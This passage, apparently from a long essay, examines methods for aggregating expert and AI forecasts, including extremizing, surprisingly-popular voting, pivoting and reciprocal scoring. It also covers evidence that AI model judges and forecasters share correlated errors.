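The 2022 paper also uses the BIN model to compare ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, as expected from the algebra, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information. Averages also tend to be too close to 50%. This is partly because of noise, since an answer near 100% has far more room to move down than up, and partly because each judge often has only some of the evidence.

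Suppose five judges start from even odds, and each finds a different clue that would justify an answer of 70% on its own. Their average is 70%. But each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all five together multiply them by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, which justifies 98.6%. Extremizing corrects for this by raising the odds of the average to a power greater than 1, which moves the answer away from 50%. In this example the right power is 5. If all five judges had found the same clue, 70% would already be correct and the right power would be 1. The best power therefore depends on how much the judges' evidence overlaps, which an organiser can estimate only by trying different powers on resolved questions.

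Extremizing makes shared errors worse. Let L be the logarithm of the correct odds, and suppose the panel's answer on that scale is L/a + b. Dividing by a represents the excessive caution of judges who each hold a fraction of the evidence, and b is their shared error. Raising odds to a power multiplies their logarithm, so the extremized answer is

a(L/a + b) = L + ab

The caution disappears, but the shared error is now a times as large.

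This correction can make small probabilities much less accurate. The earlier panel answered 2% because it had missed something that should triple the odds. Squaring its odds gives 0.04%, which makes the odds too low by a factor of 147 instead of 3. Shortly before AI won Olympiad gold, the XPT superforecasters gave that outcome a 2.3% chance, which the same correction would have lowered to 0.06%.

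Extremizing can move a rare event's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose five judges all start at 1%, and each finds a different reason to double the odds. Each answers about 2%. Together, their reasons multiply the odds by 32, which raises the probability to about 24%. The average answer should therefore be adjusted upward, but extremizing pushes it away from 50% and so lowers it. To combine the evidence properly, an organiser has to know the probability the judges started from. Satopää and colleagues had to assume a starting point of 50% when they tested one such method, because the tournament hadn't routinely recorded forecasters' initial beliefs. A survey on AI catastrophe could ask respondents for their initial beliefs.

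### Two wordings of one question

An organiser can look for shared error before any forecast resolves by asking similar people about the same development in different words. AI Impacts did this in its 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. Others were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2116.

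An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later. The organisers had assigned the questions at random, and hundreds of people answered each one. Even if independent noise typically put each person's answer off by 100 years, the average of 500 answers would typically be off by only about 4.5 years, so such noise can't explain the gap.

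Let T₁ be the right date for tasks and T₂ the right date for occupations, and let b₁ and b₂ be the two groups' errors. Then

b₂ − b₁ = (2116 − 2047) + (T₁ − T₂)

Since T₂ can't be later than T₁, the two errors differ by at least 69 years, and at least one group is wrong by 34.5 years or more. We can calculate this lower limit without knowing the outcome, but we can't tell from it which group is off by that much, or in which direction. If the correct date for both is 2040, the groups' dates are 7 and 76 years too late. If it is 2130, they are 83 and 14 years too early.

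The calculation assumes that respondents took the questions literally, and some may not have. The survey told them to consider feasibility and not adoption, but someone who thinks of doctors or judges may still picture a machine that patients and voters have accepted. The 2116 date would then be an answer to a different question and needn't be wrong. Unlike the other group, those who got the occupation question had also first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do, which probably brought obstacles to mind.

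The gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations is strong evidence that wording affects most respondents in the same way, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about AI. It also doesn't suggest a missing consideration, because most respondents could presumably have worked out how tasks relate to occupations if they had seen both questions together.

### What disagreement does reveal

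The spread of a panel's answers can't reveal a shared error, since answers alone never identify one, but it does set a minimum for individual error. For any panel,

average of (xᵢ − T)² = spread² + (x̄ − T)²

The last term can't be negative, so a typical judge must be at least as far from the truth as from the panel's average.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast AI's effects on the economy. Forecasters gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and ranges for outcomes such as economic growth and labour force participation (the share of adults who have or want a job). The researchers pooled these forecasts and divided the total variance into four parts. The table shows the results for economists and AI professionals together.

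| Outcome | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Growth, 2050 | 69.1% | 26.3% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 84.0% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 44.7% | 51.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

For 2030, most of the variance comes from the width of each forecaster's own range. By 2050, disagreement between forecasters accounts for about half the variance in participation. The pooled 2050 forecasts have a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so disagreement alone has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. A typical expert's central forecast must therefore be at least about that far from the best possible one.

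The table also indicates that experts would gain most from debating what a given level of AI does to employment. Their disagreement about the speed of AI hardly affects these forecasts, so if they settled it, they would still disagree about how many people will work in 2050.

The scenarios matter so little because the experts expect similar growth in all of them. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.9% under moderate progress and 3.5% under rapid progress. The researchers give an invented example in which two forecasters expect growth of 6% and 8% under rapid progress and about 2% otherwise, and the choice of scenario accounts for 89% of the variance.

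Real experts may be right that rapid progress would add only one or two percentage points to growth by 2030, since new technology takes time to spread. Or they may all have missed some way it would add much more. The decomposition can't show which is true, because an equal error in every growth forecast would leave the percentages in the table unchanged.

Cooke's panels can be used to test whether agreement indicates reliability, because the true values are known. Each expert gave a range they believed had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues about which values were plausible tended to be more reliable than the others in panels whose ranges were generally reliable, but less reliable in unreliable panels. An organiser would have to know which kind of panel it was before using agreement to choose the best experts.

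### Errors too large to average out

Averaging can fail even without shared error. The rule that noise shrinks as σ²/n requires σ² to be finite, and for some distributions, which statisticians call fat-tailed, it isn't. Cooke's example is 1 divided by a random number between 0 and 1. Half the results are below 2, but one in a thousand is above 1,000 and one in a million is above a million. A thousand draws will probably include a value large enough to add 1 or more to the average on its own, and so will a million draws, so the average never converges.

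Cooke compared 10,189 expert estimates with the true values and found that the running average of their percentage errors kept jumping as more estimates were added. Averaging the experts' central estimates was barely more accurate than picking one expert at random, and larger panels tended to have larger average errors.

Percentage errors make the problem look worse than some other scales would. If the true value is tiny, a modest absolute error becomes an enormous percentage error, and one panel's average was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. But the running average kept growing even when Cooke excluded all true values below 0.1.

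Probabilities are safer to average because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Their standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points, so the independent noise in an average of 100 judges is at most 5 points. Averaging the logarithms of the odds removes this limit, because those logarithms are unbounded. If nine judges say 2% and a tenth says one in a trillion, the ordinary average is 1.8%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 0.2%.

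Forecasts of dates have no upper limit either. If 99 people in 2026 expect a development in 2050 and one expects it in 10,000 years, the average date is about 2150, while the median stays at 2050. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues against combining single-number estimates by any method when their errors are fat-tailed. That seems too strong for medians, which converge on the truth if the estimates err independently and are equally likely to be too high or too low.

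Cooke instead asks each expert for a probability distribution and combines the distributions. In 49 panels, the average of the experts' central estimates was wrong by about 1,470 times the true value. The median of their combined distributions was wrong by 3.8 times the true value with equal weights, and by 2.2 times when experts with better records got more weight. When experts gave distributions, adding experts and making the panel more diverse also made it more reliable. An expert who thinks a very large value is possible but unlikely can give it a small probability, which keeps that value from dominating the average.

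## Finding a consideration that only a few judges know

If five judges out of 100 know a consideration that shifts their estimates by 15 points, it shifts the panel's average by only three quarters of a point. An organiser can't simply trust the five, because any large panel also includes people who give unusual answers for bad reasons. But people who know something unusual often realise that it is unusual. An organiser can use this by also asking every judge to predict the other judges' answers.

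### Answers that are more popular than predicted

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes picking the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than respondents predicted on average. In one example, people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what percentage of others would say yes. Most said yes, since Philadelphia is a large and historic city, and expected almost everyone to agree. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and expected to be in the minority. The yes vote fell short of the average prediction, so the rule correctly picked "no".

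The theory behind the rule compares two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes in the actual world. Respondents know these percentages but not which world they are in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote of 60% is lower than predicted. If Philadelphia were the capital, the yes vote would be 90%, higher than predicted. The majority says yes in both worlds, but in each world only the right answer gets more votes than predicted.

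Asking people how confident they are can't replace the second question. Prelec and colleagues construct two cases in which ideal reasoners give the same votes and confidences, even though the right answers are opposite. One case is based on Philadelphia and the other on Columbia, the real capital of South Carolina.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
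| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

This doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's proof that answers alone can't identify a shared error, because the method adds an assumption about the respondents. Prelec and colleagues prove that the surprisingly popular answer to a two-way question is the best one given the available evidence, if the panel is infinitely large, its members reason perfectly, and not everyone votes for the right answer. Members' private evidence must also be independent given the true answer, and they must know how common each piece of evidence would be if either answer were true. The rule still works if people predict votes only for the case they think more likely. Respondents who give up and predict an even split only pull the result towards the majority's answer.

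The experiments covered 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on capitals and 14% fewer on trivia. The capitals suited the method unusually well, because every statement named the state's most populous city as its capital, an easy mistake for people who don't know the answer.

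The art results are closer to the problem of estimating rare catastrophes. People who can't identify a painting reasonably assume that it is cheap, because most paintings are. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but there was only a 10% chance that a majority would. Everyone's vote included the same assumption, so voting counted it once per person. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting a high price with only about 25% of the votes.

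### Correcting an average for what everyone counted

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, developed a similar correction for numerical estimates, called pivoting. Each judge gives an estimate and predicts the average estimate of the others. Let f̄ be the average of the judges' own estimates and ḡ the average of their predictions. If a share p of the judges have private information and give it a weight w in their own estimates, the best correction for a large panel is

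estimate = f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ) / (pw)

Suppose many judges estimate how often a coin lands heads. They all see the same ten tosses, seven of them heads, and each also sees ten private tosses. The coin is fair, so the private tosses average 50% heads. Judges who weight both samples equally give an average estimate of 60%, because the lucky public sample is in every answer. To predict the others' average, a judge combines the public 70% with a guess about the others' private tosses. The natural guess is the judge's own estimate, which averages 60%, so the predictions average 65%. Here p is 1 and w is 0.5, and the formula gives

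60 + (60 − 65) / 0.5 = 50

An organiser rarely knows p or w. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot treats both as 1, which gives 2f̄ − ḡ, or 55% in the example. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) doubles the correction to get 3f̄ − 2ḡ, which happens to give the exact answer in the example. Rilling proves that, under the model's assumptions, this is the largest fixed correction that never does worse on average than the plain mean of a large panel, whatever p and w are. The table shows typical errors for six of Rilling's twelve datasets, and the multiplier of f̄ − ḡ that would have worked best in hindsight.

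| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 | 5.7 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 | 7.8 |
| Biased coins, some judges with private tosses | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Hardest science questions | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 | 5.7 |
| Basketball, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 | 5.7 |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 1.6 |

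The neutral pivot beat the plain average in all twelve datasets, though it did poorly with panels of about five judges. Only the basketball data involved future events, and the pivot's gains there were only 3% and 1%.

These cautious multipliers are far too small when very few judges know something. In the panel of 100, suppose 95 judges answer 10% and expect everyone else to do the same. The other five answer 25% and, knowing that few share their knowledge, predict an average of 10.75%. The average answer, f̄, is then 10.75%, and the average prediction, ḡ, is 10.04%. The minimal pivot gives 11.5% and the neutral pivot 12.2%, but the right answer is 25%. The correct multiplier would be 1/0.05, or 20, but a multiplier that large is dangerous because if carelessness made the judges' predictions of the average half a point too low, the estimate would rise by 10 points.

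Small probabilities cause another difficulty. In an online appendix, Palley and Soll report that the minimal pivot helped most with coins that landed heads about half the time, and less with coins that nearly always landed the same way. If a panel's average is 2% and its members expected that average to be 5%, the minimal pivot is −1%, which is impossible for a probability.

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) instead weights each judge by the gap between their own forecast and the average they predict for others. In the panel of 100, the 95 judges would get no weight and the estimate would be 25%. On 500 school science questions, a version of this method scored 6.6 points higher than the simple average on a 100-point scale, and 3.4 points higher than the better of two versions of the minimal pivot. But that version also extremized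 the result by raising the odds to the power 2.5. In the panel, this would turn the correct 25% into 6%, which is further from the truth than the original average.

### Tests on events that had not yet happened

One would expect the surprisingly popular method to help less with forecasts than with facts, because someone can know for certain that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but few fans know anything that settles next week's game. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the method in three preregistered studies, reported in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* The table compares its percentage of correct predictions with that of the statistical forecasting site FiveThirtyEight.

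| Events and forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Same games, top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US elections, online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Same elections, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Same elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
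| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method had a small advantage among people who had proved their knowledge and a negligible one among the others. Among the football experts, the difference was two and a half games out of 216, which could easily be luck. In an earlier study of football forecasts, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that the method did worse than a simple majority even among people who considered themselves extremely knowledgeable.

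A much larger comparison, *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026), also gives little reason to expect a reliable gain. In it, 129 research teams submitted ways of combining forecasts from 1,182 people about economics, politics, climate and sports. Many algorithms beat the mean and median, especially in politics and climate, but the researchers found almost no feature that consistently explained which ones would. The main exception was the use of past outcomes, which predicted greater accuracy in politics and climate, but forecasts of AI catastrophe have no past outcomes to use.

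### Mistaken minorities and considerations nobody knows

Suppose the panel of 100 votes on whether the risk is above 20%. The five vote yes and expect 5% to agree, while the 95 vote no and expect nobody to vote yes. The average prediction of the yes vote is about 0.25% and the actual vote is 5%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. This is the right result if the five know something true, but the votes and predictions would be the same if they shared a mistaken theory and realised that few others believed it. The proof excludes this case by assuming that everyone knows how often such evidence turns up in each world, but a judge who has never heard of a consideration can't know that. When an answer is surprisingly popular, it is therefore better to ask the minority for its reasons than to adopt its estimate on that basis.

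If nobody knows the missing consideration, the second question adds no information. In the earlier example with true risks of 10% and 25%, the judges' own answers and their predictions of each other's answers would be the same in both worlds. In Rilling's model, a judge with only shared information gives the same number for the estimate and the prediction, so f̄ equals ḡ and any multiple of their difference is zero. Under the surprisingly popular method, no answer is more popular than predicted, because nobody has evidence that makes the vote differ between the worlds.

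Real people predict each other imperfectly, so some gap will usually appear anyway. If there were no gap, that would suggest that no sizeable group of judges thinks it knows something the others don't, but not that the panel has thought of everything. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their method can give the wrong answer when the evidence is incomplete or misleading, and they recommend asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

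### Paying forecasters to agree with another group

Predictions of other people's answers can also help reward forecasters on questions that won't resolve for decades. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring forecasters by how closely they predict other forecasters' answers, such as the median of a separate group working on the same question. As *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, if each team expects the others to strive for accuracy, the natural choice for all of them is the most accurate answer. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues on questions with known outcomes, forecasters paid this way were as accurate as those paid for predicting the outcomes themselves, and both groups did better than a control group.

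An obvious objection is that the payment discourages people from using an unusual consideration. Suppose a forecaster would say 10% without it and 25% with it, and believes there is a chance q that the other group's median will also reflect it. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, the best answer is

10 + 15q

A forecaster who found the consideration in a prominent report might put q at 90% and answer 23.5%. A forecaster with private test results might put q at 5% and answer 10.75%, barely different from the answer they would give without the results. The objection is therefore right about considerations that a forecaster expects others to miss, which are the ones an organiser most needs to find. Equal accuracy in the experiment doesn't refute the objection, because a method can do well on ordinary questions and still lose a rare insight.

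Asking forecasters for their own estimates as well as their predictions of others' estimates would help, since the gap between the two would show who thinks they know something unusual. But forecasters would receive no reward for their own estimates. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest extending the approach to explanations by testing how well forecasters predict which explanations others will judge insightful. That could reward people who recognise good reasons, though it would help less when most readers wrongly dismiss a reason.

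LEAP ran into a related problem in 2025. Its organisers wanted experts' views on whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. To make the question scorable, they asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the report by Murphy and colleagues first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, the organisers corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

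LEAP scored answers by squared error. Under that rule, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a probability P, and expects a share a of the panel to choose it if it happens and a share b if it doesn't, should answer Pa + (1 − P)b. Very different values of P, a and b can therefore produce the same answer of 23%.

| Probability of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Answer |
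|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Some respondents probably gave a probability anyway, and one superforecaster later said that he had misread the question. So the 28%, 49% and 23% used in the earlier calculation of how AI risk depends on the speed of progress are not true probabilities. But the calculation's main result, that being certain of rapid progress would at most double the experts' risk estimate, doesn't depend on them.

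It was sensible to ask forecasters what a future panel would choose, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario arrived, but anyone can count the panelists' choices. The panel will also have seen what happened, so a forecaster with an unusual reason to expect rapid progress can hope that events will have convinced the panelists, which isn't possible with a group answering today. But LEAP asked only for a prediction of other people's answers, and both the surprisingly popular method and pivoting also need the respondent's own answer. Asking for each forecaster's own probability as well as the predicted shares would have distinguished the beliefs in the table.

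### Reading the reasons behind unusual forecasts

An organiser who suspects that a few judges know something can also read the judges' rationales. LEAP's first three surveys produced 1.7 million words of them, so the organiser needs to choose where to start. The most extreme forecasts are an obvious choice, though how much they help depends on the noise. Suppose that five of 100 judges know a consideration that raises their answers by 15 points, and the organiser reads the rationales behind the ten highest answers. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected number of informed judges among those ten is as follows.

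| Standard deviation of noise | Among the ten highest | Among ten chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 20 points | 1.4 | 0.5 |

When judgments are very noisy, most outliers reflect noise rather than a consideration that other judges missed. Prizes can produce more outliers. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) points out that tournaments on Metaculus, where only the top few places earn money, encourage forecasters to distort their probabilities to improve their chances of winning. These tournaments also discourage sharing information, so the best-informed forecasters may write the least.

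Ranking judges by the gap between their own answer and their prediction of the average answer should work better than ranking them by their answers alone. In Rilling's model, a judge who has no private information but misreads the shared evidence makes the same error in both numbers, so the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The organiser should look for large gaps in both directions, since a judge who knows of a safeguard that others have overlooked would give a lower estimate.

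Many of these judges may not have explained their forecasts. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, about a tenth of respondents explained their revenue forecasts. At that rate, the chance that none of five informed judges explains their forecast is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Asking the ten judges with the largest gaps for their reasons would take little effort and reduce this problem considerably. An open question at the end of the survey could also collect considerations that don't fit under any of the forecasts.

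The next step is to break the rationales into separate reasons and count how many judges gave each one. For some topics, such as the cognitive limitations of AI, LEAP asked for free-text answers and used the most common ones to write a forecasting question for the next survey. That is a sensible way to choose a question, but a search for neglected considerations should start with the reasons that only one or two judges gave. Most of these will be irrelevant or wrong, so someone who knows the subject has to check them.

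The organiser can then show each surviving reason to the rest of the panel, without its author's name or forecast, and ask whether they had already considered it. Those who had can say why they dismissed it. Showing the reason to a random half of the panel before everyone forecasts again would measure its effect. With 50 judges in each half and noise of 20 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 4 points. The test would therefore clearly detect a consideration that moves people by 15 points, but not one that moves them by 3.

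## Panels of AI models as forecasters and reviewers

Human forecasters often don't explain their answers, and Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI models answer in minutes and can write a rationale every time, so organisations have begun to assemble panels of them. AIRO's four models estimate catastrophic risks every week. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which presents the forecasts and reasons of three AI systems alongside forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community.

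Developers also use models as reviewers, to grade other models' answers, filter training data and monitor AI systems in use for bad behaviour. Some developers ask several models and take a majority vote, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. But the models learned from much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes. Researchers can test for shared mistakes more thoroughly in models than in people, because they can ask hundreds of models thousands of questions with known answers.

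### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best people on questions about the next few months. Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and its Pros, people whom it selects for their forecasting record and clear rationales. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions and compared the two teams' combined forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

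100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / Pros' probability of what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table's last column converts the average score into a typical gap between the two teams' probabilities.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability of what happened, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
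| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The difference in the last result, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament, in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people.

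Results on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, are similar. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, is itself a panel in which several models make forecasts and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final answer. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

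Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much these results mean. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection applies to any panel. Forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown, which suggests that it was mostly copying them. Even very different models will share errors if they copy the same price. AIRO's models search the web and may well find published estimates such as LEAP's. If they do, agreement between the two panels is weaker evidence than it would be if their forecasts were independent.

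Alexander agrees that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, and thinks the open problem is how quickly its performance drops on other kinds of questions. Conditional forecasts, which ask what would follow if something else happened, are one example. A question about an AI catastrophe by 2100 is even less like the questions in forecasting contests. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as people have.

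The contests also show that a larger panel of models can be worse than a small one. In spring 2026 the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The added bots were less skilled, and many of them probably made the same mistakes or lacked the same information, since unrelated errors would mostly cancel in a median of 274 forecasts.

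### How often models make the same mistake

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For every pair of models, it measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

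More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model grading another's answers accepts any wrong answer that it would also have given, so the models acting as judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because a well-written test question has one tempting wrong option that people would also tend to pick. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and two good models that both give the true answer to such a question count as sharing an error. This could explain part of why more accurate models share more errors.

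Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors cost a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of judges, the nine were worth

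9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member and with a simulation in which each judge keeps the same error rates but errs independently.

| Test | Effective number | Majority vote | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
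|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better response (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first test, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 of them (90.9%) and wrong on 29. With independent errors, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 5,000 cases, so a developer who relied on that figure would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of several hundred.

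Changing the wording of the instructions hardly affected the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46 and made the panel slightly less accurate. At least on this task, longer rationales don't make a panel more independent.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the three sentence tests, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people because the answer key is the annotators' majority view, so a mistake that most of them make counts as a right answer, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. The estimate also comes from drawing labels at random from the pooled answers, which hides any tendency of particular annotators to err together.

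### Shared errors in forecasts

Randomness in outcomes inflates the correlation between forecast errors, so the true correlation behind the 0.77 that Spiro found for three older models could be as low as about 0.53. Some of Spiro's 568 questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the answers may have been in their training data. Spiro also reports results without the 154 questions on which all three models gave confident, correct forecasts. For the remaining 414, the same calculation gives a lower limit of nearly 0.6, taking the human community's squared error of 0.100 as the most that chance could contribute. At that correlation, three models are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

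All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, an error that the correlation doesn't measure. Each model received only the question and some background text, so all three may have lacked the same recent news, a shared omission that a web search might fix. Current forecasting systems do search the web, so their errors could be less correlated than those of these three models, unless they all find the same articles.

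### Asking the same models many more times

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether collecting many answers, which is inexpensive with AI models, can make up for correlated errors. They used five openly available models and 335 yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They asked each model each question 25 times, with settings that make its answers vary, and combined the answers in five ways, including majority voting, weighting by confidence and the surprisingly popular method.

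None of the five methods reliably beat a single answer. On 100 factual questions, for example, majority voting raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% but left the largest model's at 70%. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as tossing a coin. An accuracy measured on 100 questions can easily be 10 points off, so the study rules out the large gains that 25 independent opinions would bring, but not modest ones.

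Repeating a question mostly produced the same answer in different words. Raising the setting that controls randomness changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Competition mathematics gives stronger evidence that models share errors, because a wrong answer there can be almost any number. When several models got such a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong number 53% of the time.

The researchers also asked models what percentage of language models would answer yes. These predictions followed the actual votes closely, while the models' confidence in their own answers was only weakly related to whether those answers were right. The surprisingly popular method needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the others to be wrong, and these panels rarely had one, even though the models predicted each other well.

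On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the test's creators had rejected questions that leading models could answer, and any method that relies on models' votes will do badly on questions chosen that way.

In a final experiment, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Although no answer was correct, some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale corrects for a shared tendency to choose the same letter, so the choices must have depended on the strings in similar ways. Perhaps the models tended to pick a letter that appeared in the string. Whatever the cause, models can agree for reasons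 unrelated to the question.

### Contradictions that prove a shared error

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) presents a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two models share some errors. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, and each model judges the two claims separately. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and an observer can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

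Gorbett and colleagues have two models judge pairs of claims, one true and one false. They call the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims the consistency floor, because the true rate of shared errors can't be lower. In their example, the models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while the true rate of shared errors is 10%.

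The other four shared errors leave no proof, because at least one of the models rejected the true claim. The table shows what an observer who doesn't know the right answers can conclude when both models accept the false claim.

| First model accepts | Second model accepts | What the observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | The models certainly share an error |
| Both claims | Only the false claim | The first model has made an error, but the second may be right |
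| Only the false claim | Only the false claim | Nothing, because the models would look the same if they were both right |

Answers alone also give an upper limit, but it is nearly useless. If the two models accept at least one claim in common in 90 of the 100 pairs, the observer knows only that they share an error in between 6% and 90% of pairs. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no tighter limits are possible without further assumptions. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result that answers alone can't identify a shared error. The lower limit is an exception, but only for contradictions, where logic provides the outside information.

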